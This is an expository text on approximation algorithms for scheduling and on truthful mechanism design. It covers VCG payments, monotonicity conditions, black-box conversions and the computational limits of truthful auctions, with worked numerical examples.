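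In practice, advice about a good schedule would come from past data and could be wrong. The algorithm in *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (Baba, Bampis and Mitropoulos, 2026) fixes a predicted assignment of the long tasks, tries every way of adding at most K more long assignments, and rounds the remaining tasks. It also runs the algorithm of Lenstra and colleagues and returns the best schedule found, so the ratio never exceeds 2.

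If the prediction is right, the ratio is 1 + ε. This ratio still holds if the prediction leaves out at most K long tasks. If the prediction places a long task with the wrong agent, it can overload that agent, and the guarantee worsens by the size of the overload. The search covers about (nm)^K combinations, or 22,500 for three agents, 50 tasks and K = 2, compared with about 10^51 when nothing is known. In experiments with accurate predictions, the schedules were shorter than those of the classical algorithm.

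### The sum of finishing times

A planner may care about the average finishing time of the tasks rather than when the last one ends. The Hungarian algorithm can minimise the sum of finishing times in polynomial time, even on unrelated machines.

With weights, the problem is still easy for a single agent. Suppose tasks j and k are next to each other, with lengths p_j and p_k and weights w_j and w_k. Doing j first delays k by p_j, which adds w_k p_j to the weighted total, while doing k first adds w_j p_k. The best order is therefore by weight per hour, highest first, a rule Wayne Smith published in 1956. If one task takes 3 hours and has weight 3, and another takes 1 hour and has weight 2, the short one should go first, for a total of 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14 instead of 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 17.

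Two identical agents are enough to make the weighted problem NP-hard. If every task's weight equals its length, the order on each list makes no difference, and the weighted sum is

(L₁² + L₂² + Σ_j p_j²)/2,

where L₁ and L₂ are the two agents' loads. This is smallest when the loads are as equal as possible, so minimising it solves PARTITION.

The same formula shows why uneven loads raise this objective less than they raise the makespan. For tasks of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 hours, an even split between two agents gives a makespan of 5 and a weighted sum of 35. Loads of 6 and 4 raise the makespan by 20%, to 6, but the sum by only 3%, to 36. For any number of identical agents, giving the tasks in Smith's order to whichever agent is free first has an approximation ratio of (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21, as Kawaguchi and Kyan proved in 1986. More complex algorithms achieve 1 + ε.

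For the weighted sum of completion times on unrelated machines, Hoogeveen, Schuurman and Woeginger showed in 1998 that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a ratio of 1 + ε for every ε > 0 unless P = NP. Solving a fractional version and then assigning each task by an independent lottery achieves 3/2. Later algorithms make the lotteries depend on one another, so that one agent is less likely to receive many tasks, and Shi Li reached about 1.36 in 2024. These algorithms improve on the ratio of the standard rounding method, which no one has yet done for makespan.

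If some tasks must precede others, minimising the weighted sum is NP-hard even for one agent, and the best known ratio is 2. For the makespan, Graham's 1966 rule has a ratio below 2 for identical agents even when tasks must follow an order, but that ratio approaches 2 as agents are added. Svensson proved that if no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than 2 for the weighted sum with one agent, none can do so for the makespan with identical agents, even if every task takes one hour. The premise follows from the stronger version of the Unique Games Conjecture that Bansal and Khot assumed, but that version is still unproved.

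For decades, nobody knew whether the ordered makespan problem was NP-hard for three agents and one-hour tasks. In *A (1+epsilon)-Approximation for Makespan Scheduling with Precedence Constraints Using LP Hierarchies*, Levey and Rothvoss describe it as one of the last four open problems from Garey and Johnson's 1979 book on NP-completeness. Their algorithm finds a schedule within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum for any fixed number of agents, in slightly more than quasi-polynomial time. The polynomial-time algorithm for three identical machines in the *OpenAI Math Collection* appears to settle the question.

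## Why a good approximation algorithm need not be truthful

In the nine-task instance, agent 0 wants all nine tasks for 10, nine other agents want one each for 3.3, and the greedy √m rule picks agent 0 by a score of 3.33 to 3.3. If the mechanism adds VCG payments, agent 0 must pay 29.7 for a bundle worth 10, because the other agents would get 29.7 in total without agent 0 and get nothing with it. If agent 0 reported a value of 9, it would lose, pay nothing and be 19.7 better off.

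Agent 1, which wants a single task worth 3.3 to it, gains by exaggerating. If it reports 3.4, its score exceeds agent 0's, and all nine small bids win. Without agent 1, the greedy rule would have picked agent 0, for a welfare of 10. With agent 1, the other eight small agents get a total of 26.4. The VCG formula charges agent 1 the difference, 10 − 26.4 = −16.4, so agent 1 receives 16.4 as well as its task, a gain of 19.7.

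Both lies raise welfare from 10 to 29.7, also a gain of 19.7. Because VCG payments tie an agent's utility to social welfare, an agent gains from lying only if the lie leads the algorithm to a better allocation. This can't happen with an exact algorithm, which already finds the best allocation, but it can happen with an approximation algorithm.

Lies meant to help may fail to, because each agent has to guess what the others will report. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) describes an auction that gives a single item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Suppose Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid just below Alice,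 and in some situations Carol ends up with the item.

### Which algorithms VCG payments can make truthful

Nisan and Ronen prove that almost no approximation algorithm is truthful with VCG payments. Their theorem covers auctions in which an agent may have any valuation, as long as extra items never make it worse off. If VCG payments make a deterministic algorithm truthful, then, apart from ties, the algorithm always picks the best allocation from some fixed set, called its range. One such algorithm sells all the items as a single bundle to the highest bidder.

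To see why, suppose the algorithm picks allocation x for the valuations v, although its range contains a better allocation y.

1. Take some reports for which the algorithm picks y. Change them one agent at a time, so that each agent places an enormous value on its own part of y. The algorithm must keep picking y, or some agent could gain by misreporting.
2. Now change the agents one at a time to their valuations in v. At every step y is still the best allocation in the range, and the agent that has just changed could obtain it by reporting the enormous value. Truthfulness therefore requires the algorithm to pick y without that lie.
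3. After the last change, the algorithm picks y for v, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose a mechanism's range omits some allocation, and each agent wants only the set of items that allocation would give it. No two agents compete, yet at least one fails to get an item that nobody else wants. The greedy rule gives every agent what it wants here, as most natural algorithms do, but it is not optimal in general, so VCG payments cannot make it truthful. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time mechanism that is truthful with VCG payments sometimes fails to give an item to the only agent that wants it.

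The result is harsher when tasks impose costs on the agents. Nisan and Ronen consider problems, such as buying a route through a network, in which costs have no upper limit and each agent's cost depends only on its own tasks. If VCG payments make a non-optimal algorithm truthful for such a problem, its total cost can be arbitrarily far above the minimum, even with a fixed number of agents. The proof starts from an input where the algorithm misses the optimum and raises every cost that the optimal allocation does not incur. The algorithm must still miss the optimum, because otherwise an agent could have gained on the original input by reporting the higher costs. Raising these costs far enough makes every other allocation arbitrarily expensive, while the cost of the optimal one stays the same.

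These theorems concern VCG payments and their weighted versions, not truthful mechanisms in general. Nisan and Ronen left open whether the auction theorem also holds when valuations have an upper limit or the algorithm makes random choices.

A designer can keep VCG payments by solving smaller problems exactly. Zhang and de Weerdt, in *VCG-based Truthful Mechanisms for Social Task Allocation*, study agents that contribute resources to their neighbours' tasks and may hide some of what they have. For example, an agent with resources 1 and 2 might be assigned a task worth 10 that needs both, although it would prefer one worth 20 that needs only resource 2. It can avoid the first task by hiding resource 1. Their mechanism splits the network's tasks into groups and finds the best allocation for each. It is truthful and runs in polynomial time but has no guaranteed approximation ratio. In simulations,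 it did well on small-world networks, which have tight local clusters and a few long-range links.

Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, measured how often a greedy rule misses the optimal allocation in simulated markets where AI agents buy services that rely on shared computing capacity. Each shared resource has a set of final services that depend on it. If every pair of these sets is either nested or disjoint, the greedy rule finds the exact optimum. When two sets partly overlapped, the rule missed the optimum in 14.7% of the high-demand rounds, and truthfulness also failed where the rule missed the optimum.

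Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism lets an agent report its valuation and add an appeal, a suggestion to run the algorithm on different inputs. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggested input, then keeps the allocation with the highest welfare according to the original reports. Agent 0 could report 10 and suggest a run in which it bids 9, which finds the allocation worth 29.7. An agent therefore has no reason to tell a lie it knows would help, because it can submit the same lie as an appeal. This is weaker than truthfulness, since a lie the agent has not thought of might still have helped.

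### One private number per agent

Other payments can make some allocation rules truthful when VCG payments cannot. Suppose first that everyone knows which bundle each agent wants, so an agent's only private information is how much it values that bundle. A deterministic rule can then be part of a truthful mechanism exactly when it is monotone, meaning that a winner would still win with a higher bid. Under such a rule, each agent has a critical value, and it wins if it bids above that value and loses if it bids below. Winners pay their critical value and losers pay nothing.

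In the nine-task instance, agent 0's critical value is 3.3 × √9 = 9.9, the bid at which its score equals that of the small bids. It wins, pays 9.9 and gains 0.1. A higher bid would not change the price, and a losing bid would forfeit the gain. If the bundle were worth only 9.8 to agent 0, an honest bid would lose, and overbidding enough to win would mean paying 9.9, more than the bundle is worth to it.

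The payment must equal the critical value. If the price were 9.5, an agent with a value of 9.7 would lose by bidding honestly but could gain 0.2 by overbidding. If the price were 10.5, an agent with a value of 10 would win by bidding honestly but pay 0.5 more than its value.

Lehmann and colleagues show that the greedy √m rule is truthful with critical payments even if the agents' bundles are also secret. A higher value or a smaller bundle raises an agent's score and moves its bid up the list. The rule makes the same decisions as before on the bids still ahead of it, so a bid that was accepted in its old position is still accepted, which makes the rule monotone.

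To find a winner's payment, the mechanism reruns the rule without that agent and finds the highest-scoring accepted bid that overlaps the agent's bundle. The agent pays that bid's score times √s, where s is the number of tasks in the agent's bundle. If no accepted bid overlaps the bundle, the agent pays nothing.

An agent cannot gain by misstating its bundle. A set that lacks one of the tasks it needs is worthless to it. Adding tasks increases √s and can make the bundle overlap more bids, so the price is at least as high. For single-minded agents, a truthful mechanism can therefore achieve a ratio of √m. This is nearly the best that any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee if P ≠ NP, so requiring truthfulness adds almost nothing to the loss from limited computing time.

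### Several private numbers per agent

An agent that would accept either of two bundles has at least two private numbers, and raising its bid for one bundle can make it lose the other. The condition that replaces monotonicity comes from comparing two reports the agent could make.

Fix the other agents' reports. Suppose that an agent receives the set S and pays p if it reports the valuation v, and receives S′ and pays p′ if it reports v′. If v is its true valuation, it must not gain by reporting v′:

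v(S) − p ≥ v(S′) − p′.

If v′ is its true valuation, it must not gain by reporting v:

v′(S′) − p′ ≥ v′(S) − p.

When we add the two inequalities, the payments cancel, which leaves

v(S) − v(S′) ≥ v′(S) − v′(S′).

This condition is called weak monotonicity. If an agent changes its report and receives S instead of S′ as a result, its reported value for S minus its reported value for S′ must not be lower than before. When S is the bundle that a single-minded agent wants and S′ is the empty bundle, the condition reduces to ordinary monotonicity.

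Weak monotonicity doesn't involve payments, so if an allocation rule violates it, no payments can make the rule truthful. This example adapts one by Lehmann and colleagues. Agent 1 bids 10 for task A. Agent 2 wants either task B alone or A and B together, and may bid on each option. The greedy √m rule accepts at most one of Agent 2's bids.

| Agent 2's value for B | Agent 2's value for A and B | Score for A and B | Agent 2 receives | Added value of A |
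|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15 | 10.6 | A and B | 6 |
| 1 | 14 | 9.9 | B | 13 |

Agent 1's score is 10, so agent 2 receives task A when A adds 6 to its value, but not when A adds 13. No payments can make this rule truthful, because to get honest reports the mechanism would have to charge at most 6 more for both tasks than for B alone in the first row, and at least 13 more in the second.

Weak monotonicity is always necessary for a truthful deterministic mechanism. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that it is also sufficient if there are finitely many outcomes and the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible.

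### Machines that differ only in speed

VCG payments do not suit makespan, even with unlimited computing time. But if the machines are related, meaning that they differ only in speed, each agent's only private information is again a single number, its speed. Task sizes are public, and an agent with speed s needs 1/s hours per unit of work. Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos showed in 2001 that a scheduling rule for such agents can be part of a truthful mechanism if and only if reporting a lower speed never gets an agent more work.

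Standard approximation algorithms can violate this condition. Suppose three tasks have sizes 3, 2 and 2, and agent 1 has speed 1. A greedy rule takes the tasks from largest to smallest and gives each to the agent that would finish it first.

| Agent 2's speed | Its work under the greedy rule | Greedy makespan | Its work in the best schedule | Minimum makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 | 4.00 | 4 | 3.64 |
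| 0.9 | 4 | 4.44 | 3 | 4.00 |

The greedy makespan is at most about 11% above the minimum, yet the greedy rule gives agent 2 more work when it is slower. At speed 1.1, agent 2 gets the task of size 3 and agent 1 gets the other two. At speed 0.9, they swap, and agent 2 gets the two smaller tasks, which together are larger than 3. The optimal schedule gives agent 2 less work at the lower speed, so it meets the truthfulness requirement that the greedy rule violates.

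Payments for the optimal schedule extend the idea of a critical value. For each unit of work it does, an agent receives the highest cost per unit at which the rule would still have assigned it that unit. Here agent 2 gets at least two units if it needs at most 3.5 hours per unit, a third if it needs at most 5/3 hours, and a fourth if it needs at most 1 hour. If its speed is 1.1 and an hour of work costs it 1, it receives 3.5 + 3.5 + 1.67 + 1 = 9.67 for 3.64 hours, a gain of 6.03. If it claimed a speed of 0.9, it would receive 8.67 for 2.73 hours, a gain of 5.94.

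Finding the minimum makespan is NP-hard, so a fast truthful mechanism needs a monotone approximation algorithm. Archer and Tardos gave a randomised one with a ratio of 3, which Archer later improved to 2. In *Truthful Approximation Schemes for Single-Parameter Agents* (2011), Dhangwatnotai, Dobzinski and colleagues reached 1 + ε for any fixed ε > 0 with a randomised mechanism that is truthful in expectation. The best deterministic ratio at the time was 2.8.

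Their method fixes a collection of ways to divide the work into n loads before using the reported speeds. For each division, it gives the largest load to the fastest agent, the second-largest to the second-fastest, and so on. It then chooses the division with the lowest makespan and breaks ties in a fixed order.

To see that this rule is monotone, suppose an agent slows down. No division's makespan can fall. If the chosen division's makespan stays the same, the rule chooses it again, and the agent's load stays the same or shrinks. If the makespan rises, the bottleneck is now an agent whose speed rank lies between the slowed agent's old and new ranks. The newly chosen division must give the agent at the bottleneck's rank no more work than the old division did. The slowed agent ranks no higher than the bottleneck, so its new load is at most the new load at the bottleneck's rank. That load is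 at most the old load at the same rank, which was no larger than the slowed agent's old load.

The collection of divisions must contain a nearly optimal one for any speeds the agents might have, yet still be searchable in polynomial time. To achieve this, Dhangwatnotai and colleagues treat tasks of similar size as equal and allow a few fractional tasks, then use lotteries to restore the real tasks without changing any agent's expected work. George Christodoulou and Annamária Kovács later obtained the same ratio without random choices. Truthful mechanisms for related machines therefore match the best possible polynomial-time algorithms.

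Requiring truthfulness can worsen the best achievable approximation even when each agent has only one private number. Archer and Tardos proved that truthful mechanisms cannot come arbitrarily close to the optimum when minimising the weighted sum of finishing times on related machines, even with unlimited computing time.

### Can a program convert any algorithm?

Dhangwatnotai and colleagues had to design a new algorithm for one particular problem. A general converter would save this effort by turning any approximation algorithm into a truthful mechanism with about the same ratio. A black-box converter may run the algorithm on any inputs, but it has access only to the results, not to the code or the rules that determine which allocations are valid.

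Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier (2011) proved in *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* that no such converter works in general for social welfare, even if each agent has only one private number. For every polynomial-time converter whose mechanisms are truthful in expectation, there is an algorithm whose worst-case approximation ratio the converter worsens by a factor that grows as a power of the input size. Suksompong (2017) points out in *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments* that this holds even if an agent's value can take only two levels.

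An algorithm that is not monotone is hard to repair. Suppose an agent wins with a low bid and loses with a high one. The converter can let it win with the high bid, which requires finding a good allocation that includes it, or make it lose with the low bid, which may discard a good allocation. If good allocations appear only for a few well-hidden inputs, the converter cannot find them in polynomial time and has to give up welfare.

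A converter can do better when it can rely on some known structure in the problem. Suksompong studies converters that can rely on an allocation staying valid when some winners drop out. They can keep a constant fraction of the algorithm's welfare on every input if the agents' values have a fixed number of widely spaced levels, but not for values in general. Huang, Wang and Zhou (2011), in *Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, preserve essentially the whole ratio for symmetric problems, in which any valid allocation remains valid when agents trade places. Symmetry fails when single-minded agents want different bundles, because which agents can win together then depends on which bundles overlap.

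### Conversion through linear programming

Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, avoid the impossibility result by accepting only certain algorithms and by using the constraints of the problem. Their method applies to packing problems, in which an allocation remains valid if some agents lose their sets. The algorithm must always find a real allocation worth at least 1/α of the best fractional one, whatever values it receives. The conversion has four steps:

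1. Solve the linear program over fractions of sets, and compute VCG payments for the solution. Because the solution is an exact optimum among fractional allocations, honesty is best for every agent.
2. Divide all shares and payments by α. This divides every agent's utility by α, whatever it reports, so honesty remains best.
3. Find a lottery over real allocations in which each agent's probability of getting a set equals its reduced share of that set.
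4. Draw an allocation from the lottery, and charge payments whose expected values equal the reduced VCG payments.

Expected utilities are the same as in step 2, so the mechanism is truthful in expectation. Expected welfare is 1/α of the fractional optimum, which is at least as high as the real optimum, so the approximation ratio is α.

The algorithm's guarantee ensures that the lottery in step 3 exists. If there were no such lottery, linear programming duality would provide a table of values for which the reduced shares are worth more than every real allocation. But for any such table, the algorithm finds a real allocation worth at least as much as the reduced shares. If the table contains negative values, the packing assumption allows the mechanism to drop the sets that have them. The ellipsoid method can construct the lottery in polynomial time by running the algorithm repeatedly.

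Take the earlier market without market-clearing prices, in which agent 1 values A and B together, or C alone, at 4, agent 2 wants A or B for 2, and agent 3 wants C for 2. The best fractional allocation, worth 7, consists entirely of half shares. With three tasks, α = 2 is always enough, so each of these shares becomes a probability of one quarter:

| Probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Welfare |
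|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | A and B | Nothing | C | 6 |
| 1/4 | C | A | Nothing | 6 |
| 1/4 | Nothing | B | Nothing | 2 |
| 1/4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 each pay 1 whenever they receive something, and agent 3 pays nothing. Expected welfare is 3.5, half the fractional optimum, while the best real allocation is worth 6. In the last draw, all three tasks remain unassigned. Assigning them would raise welfare, but the probabilities would then no longer match the reduced shares, and the proof of truthfulness would fail.

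For agents with general valuations, the conversion gives a ratio of order √m. However, it cannot use every good algorithm, because step 3 requires a guarantee that holds for all values. The greedy rule, for example, guarantees a ratio of 2 only when valuations are submodular.

The method is also less suited to a buyer hiring a team that must cover every task on a list. It then has to scale the fractional solution up by a factor of α instead of down, which can push a worker's share above 1. Lavi and Swamy's mechanism still works if the buyer may hire the same worker more than once. Otherwise, they have a solution only for workers with one private number each.

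The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2014) replaces it with a simpler method that repeatedly adjusts a set of weights and is usually faster. This change slightly weakens both the approximation ratio and the incentive to be honest.

### Conversion when the distributions are known

*Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Lucier, 2009) gives up the worst-case ratio instead. It assumes that each agent has one private number, drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows. Its converter works on any algorithm for social welfare, including those for tasks that must all be done, and loses at most an arbitrarily small amount of expected welfare.

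Honesty is then best on average, provided that the other agents are honest and their values follow the known distributions. This property, Bayesian truthfulness, requires only that an agent's average chance of winning never falls as its value rises. Let x(v) be that chance for an agent with value v. The agent's expected payment is

v × x(v) − ∫₀^v x(z) dz.

If the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at a critical value c, this formula gives a payment of c.

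Suppose an agent's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the algorithm lets it win with probability 20% if it reports 1, 90% if it reports 2 and 50% if it reports 3. The drop from 90% to 50% gives an agent with value 3 a reason to report 2. Hartline and Lucier's mechanism removes the drop. If the agent reports 2 or 3, the mechanism replaces the report with either 2 or 3, with equal probability, before running the algorithm. The agent then wins with probability 70% in both cases.

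The redrawing also increases welfare. The agent's expected value rises from (0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 3)/3 ≈ 1.17 to (0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.7 × 3)/3 ≈ 1.23, because some of the wins move from value 2 to value 3. The bids that reach the algorithm still follow the same distribution, so the other agents' chances of winning stay the same, and the mechanism can treat each agent separately. It can estimate the chances of winning by running the algorithm on random samples.

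The conversion does not preserve a guarantee for every input, because the algorithm may now optimise for redrawn values that differ from the real ones. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier's result assumes that such a guarantee is preserved.

Later work extended the conversion to agents with many private numbers, starting with *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* (Bei and Huang, 2010). *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) achieves exact Bayesian truthfulness, using a technique that turns a coin of unknown bias into one whose bias is a chosen function of the original coin's bias. These conversions take longer as the space of possible valuations grows, and the size of that space can be exponential in the number of items.

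*The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos, 2019) shows that turning an approximation algorithm into a truthful mechanism can be hard if the algorithm can only be used as a black box. This holds even for a single buyer whose values for the items are independent, add up, and come from known distributions, when only some combinations of items are available. In this setting, any conversion must either run the algorithm exponentially many times or lose a factor in welfare that grows as a power of the number of items.

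Requiring agents' payments to cover the cost of serving them can also increase the social cost. *Cost-Recovering Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Fu, Lucier and colleagues, 2013) converts algorithms that minimise social cost for agents with one private number into mechanisms that cover the cost of service on average. The expected social cost can rise by a factor of order log n, and the paper proves that in general no mechanism of this kind can avoid such an increase.

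For makespan, Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier rule out black-box converters even when the distributions are known and truthfulness and performance need to hold only on average. *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms* (2014) therefore starts instead from an algorithm for minimising the makespan plus a separate charge for each assignment. Because the charges may be negative, the minimum total can be zero, and no ordinary approximation ratio can then be guaranteed. The paper uses a guarantee that treats the makespan and the charges separately, and adapts Shmoys and Tardos's rounding method to meet it. The resulting polynomial-time mechanism has an expected makespan at most about twice that of the best Bayesian truthful mechanism, which may itself have a longer makespan than the best schedule.

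## How close truthful mechanisms come to the best allocation algorithms

Nisan and Ronen's theorem allows a designer who wants VCG payments only one kind of approximation, a maximal-in-range mechanism. This mechanism fixes a range of allocations before any reports arrive, then always chooses the best allocation in that range. It is truthful for the same reason as the full VCG mechanism. The designer must find a range that a computer can search quickly but that always contains a good allocation.

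### Handing out whole blocks

Suppose six items form three blocks, {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F}, and the mechanism hands out only whole blocks. Agent 1 wants A and B together for 6, agent 2 wants C and E together for 8, and agent 3 wants D for 5. No two agents want the same item, so the best allocation serves all three and is worth 19. But to get C and E, agent 2 must take the second and third blocks, which include the D that agent 3 wants. The best allocation in the range therefore serves agents 1 and 2, for a welfare of 14.

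Without agent 2, the others would get 11 instead of 6, so agent 2 pays 5 even though nobody else wants C or E. Agent 3 cannot gain by exaggerating, because to win D it would have to bid more than 8, and it would then pay 8 for an item worth 5 to it.

The restriction saves communication because each agent reports values for 7 sets instead of 63. With k blocks, an agent reports 2^k − 1 values, which is polynomial in m if k grows like log m. Holzman, Kfir-Dahav, Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed this mechanism in 2004. Its ratio is of order m/√k, and no other way of forming k blocks does better.

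*Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) improved the ratio by putting several partitions into the range. In the example, adding the blocks {A, B}, {C, E} and {D, F} raises welfare to 19 and lowers all payments to zero, while each agent reports 11 values. The mechanism stays truthful if it fixes the list of partitions in advance and optimises exactly over all of them.

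Qiu and Weinberg use partitions into 4k blocks, and enough of them that any 4k items lie in different blocks of at least one partition. The ratio is then m/k:

1. In the best allocation, at most m/(2k) agents receive more than 2k items each. The range allows the mechanism to give everything to one of them, which achieves at least a fraction 2k/m of their combined value.
2. Sort the remaining agents into at most m/(2k) groups whose members receive at most 4k items in total. For each group, some partition separates all these items, so the range contains an allocation that gives every member at least its optimal set. Serving the best group achieves at least a fraction 2k/m of the combined value of all the groups.
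3. The agents in step 1 or those in step 2 account for at least half the optimum, so the mechanism achieves at least a fraction k/m of it.

Random partitions have the required property. Four given items land in four different blocks with probability 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. With k items and k blocks, this probability falls exponentially in k, so the list of partitions must be exponentially long in k. When k is proportional to log m, the list has polynomial length and the ratio is of order m/log m. No maximal-in-range mechanism with polynomial communication can improve on this ratio by more than a constant factor.

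That guarantee is weak. At most m agents can receive anything, so selling all the items as one bundle already achieves a ratio of at most m. The partitions improve on this only by a logarithmic factor.

### One item each, or everything

Much better ratios are possible for subadditive valuations. In 2005, Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira proposed restricting the range to allocations in which either one agent gets everything or every agent gets at most one item. Each agent then needs to report only m + 1 values, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best allocation of the second kind.

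The ratio is at most 2√m. In the best allocation, at least half the total value goes either to agents who receive √m or more items or to agents who receive fewer. The first group has at most √m agents, so giving every item to the one who values its share most achieves at least 1/√m of the group's combined value. In the second group, by subadditivity, each agent's favourite item in its share is worth at least 1/√m of the whole share, and all these agents can receive their favourite items at once.

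Qiu and Weinberg reduced the ratio to order √(m/log m) with a mechanism that divides the items into large buckets and then divides each bucket into blocks. The mechanism either gives all the items to one agent or lets each agent take several blocks from only one bucket, which keeps the number of sets an agent must value polynomial. They also proved that no maximal-in-range mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve a ratio better than order √m/log m, even for submodular valuations.

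With 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, these ratios are about 750 for general valuations and 27 for subadditive ones. Algorithms that can assume agents are honest achieve about 100 and 2. Yet nobody has found a deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication that beats the best maximal-in-range mechanism known at the time. Some researchers conjecture that none exists.

### When truthfulness and speed together cost more than either alone

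VCG is truthful and optimal if computing time and communication are unlimited, and fast algorithms can find good approximations if agents are honest. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, gave the first significant example of a problem where requiring both truthfulness and fast computation leads to a much worse approximation than requiring either one alone. In their combinatorial public project problem, a planner chooses exactly k of m items for all the agents to share, as when a community elects a committee.

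With submodular valuations, a greedy algorithm for this problem has a ratio of e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58, but Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that efficient truthful mechanisms cannot achieve a ratio of m^(1/2−ε). They proved one version for communication and another for computing time.

The proof has two parts. First, every truthful mechanism for this problem is essentially VCG-based, so it optimises exactly over some range. Second, a range that guarantees a good ratio must be large. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a theorem about large collections of sets, implies that such a range contains every possible selection from some sizeable group of items, so the mechanism would have to solve a hard problem exactly for that group.

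The first part assumes that the planner must choose exactly k items. If the planner may choose fewer, other truthful mechanisms might exist, although this option does not help an ordinary algorithm because more items never reduce anyone's value. In an auction, where each agent cares only about its own items, truthful mechanisms that are not VCG-based are also easy to construct.

*An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski, 2010) avoids the need to classify all truthful mechanisms. When the other agents' reports are fixed, a truthful mechanism in effect offers an agent a menu with a price for each set it could receive, and gives it the set that maximises its value minus the price. The agent's own report cannot affect the prices, because otherwise it could lie to get the same set for less.

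Dobzinski shows that a mechanism with a good ratio must sometimes offer an exponentially long menu. Many sets on the menu have the same size and almost the same price, while any larger set that contains one of them costs noticeably more. He gives the agent a submodular valuation with a small bonus for one secret set on the menu. Truthfulness requires the mechanism to find that set, but value queries about other sets don't reveal which one it is.

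For submodular valuations over m items, a truthful mechanism that uses only value queries needs exponentially many of them to achieve a ratio of m^(1/2−ε), whether it is deterministic or universally truthful. A deterministic mechanism with n agents needs at least e^(m/n²)/(10n²m⁶) queries to achieve a ratio of n/10. With 100 agents and two million items, a ratio of 10 would take at least about 10^44 queries.

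In *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012) showed that the mechanism fails even when agents can submit their valuations in full, so it does not fail only because value queries reveal too little. They used submodular valuations with short descriptions. Instead of giving the bonus to a secret set, they give it to sets that encode solutions to a logical formula, so finding the agent's favourite set means solving the formula. Because the menu depends on the mechanism, they write the mechanism's own program into the agent's valuation.

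Unless NP = RP, no deterministic truthful mechanism that runs in polynomial time achieves an approximation ratio of m^(1/2−ε) for these valuations. RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms solve with errors only on "yes" instances. Dobzinski and Vondrák also proved a weaker limit for mechanisms that are truthful in expectation: for some constant γ > 0, these cannot achieve a ratio of n^γ unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm that uses a short advice string for each input length.

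Qiu and Weinberg tightened the computational limits for deterministic mechanisms to order m/log m for general valuations and √(m/log m) for submodular ones, and their mechanisms match these limits. They assumed a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's deterministic algorithm also refutes. The algorithm does not affect the slightly weaker limits of m^(1−ε) and m^(1/2−ε), which need only NP ≠ RP.

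These arguments limit the mechanism's computing power but not the agents', since truthfulness rules out even lies that an agent could find only by solving a problem too hard for the mechanism. *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects* (Buchfuhrer, 2011) gives mechanisms access to some of the agents' computing abilities. VCG-based mechanisms then achieve provably better approximation ratios for some problems, but for others the limits are as strong as before.

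Demand queries are one such ability. They make the secret set easy to find, because the agent is given a list of prices and names its choice in m bits. The bounds of Dobzinski and of Dobzinski and Vondrák therefore do not apply to mechanisms that use demand queries. A bound that also covers these mechanisms has to count communication.

### Two agents, then three

*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to prove such a gap for auctions in the communication model. For two XOS agents, polynomial communication achieves a ratio of 4/3 ≈ 1.333 if the agents are honest. No deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can beat a ratio of 240/179 ≈ 1.341 by any fixed margin.

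The gap is tiny, but it was the first to be proved. The proof uses Dobzinski's 2016 theorem that if a deterministic truthful mechanism for two XOS agents uses polynomial communication, some simultaneous protocol achieves the same ratio. In a simultaneous protocol, each agent sends a single message without seeing the other's. Assadi and colleagues show that such protocols cannot reach 4/3.

This approach does not extend to three agents. With three XOS agents, no algorithm using polynomial communication can achieve a ratio better than 27/19 ≈ 1.42, even if the agents are honest, so a limit of 1.341 for truthful mechanisms would not show that requiring truthfulness makes the problem harder.

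Ron and colleagues proved the limit of 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73 for three agents, each subadditive or single-minded, by considering the menu of a single-minded agent. Suppose the other two agents are subadditive and could together achieve a welfare of c, and let xc be the price of the single-minded agent's set S.

- If the agent values S slightly above xc, it buys S. The remaining items may be almost worthless to the other two, so welfare may be only about xc although c was possible. The ratio is 1/x.
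- If the agent values S slightly below xc, it buys nothing. The other two may not need S, so the optimum may be c + xc. But two subadditive agents cannot be sure of more than c/2 with polynomial communication. The ratio is 2(1 + x).

Lowering the price worsens the first ratio but improves the second. The two ratios are equal at x = (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.366, where both are about 2.73. If the agents are honest, a ratio of 2 is achievable.

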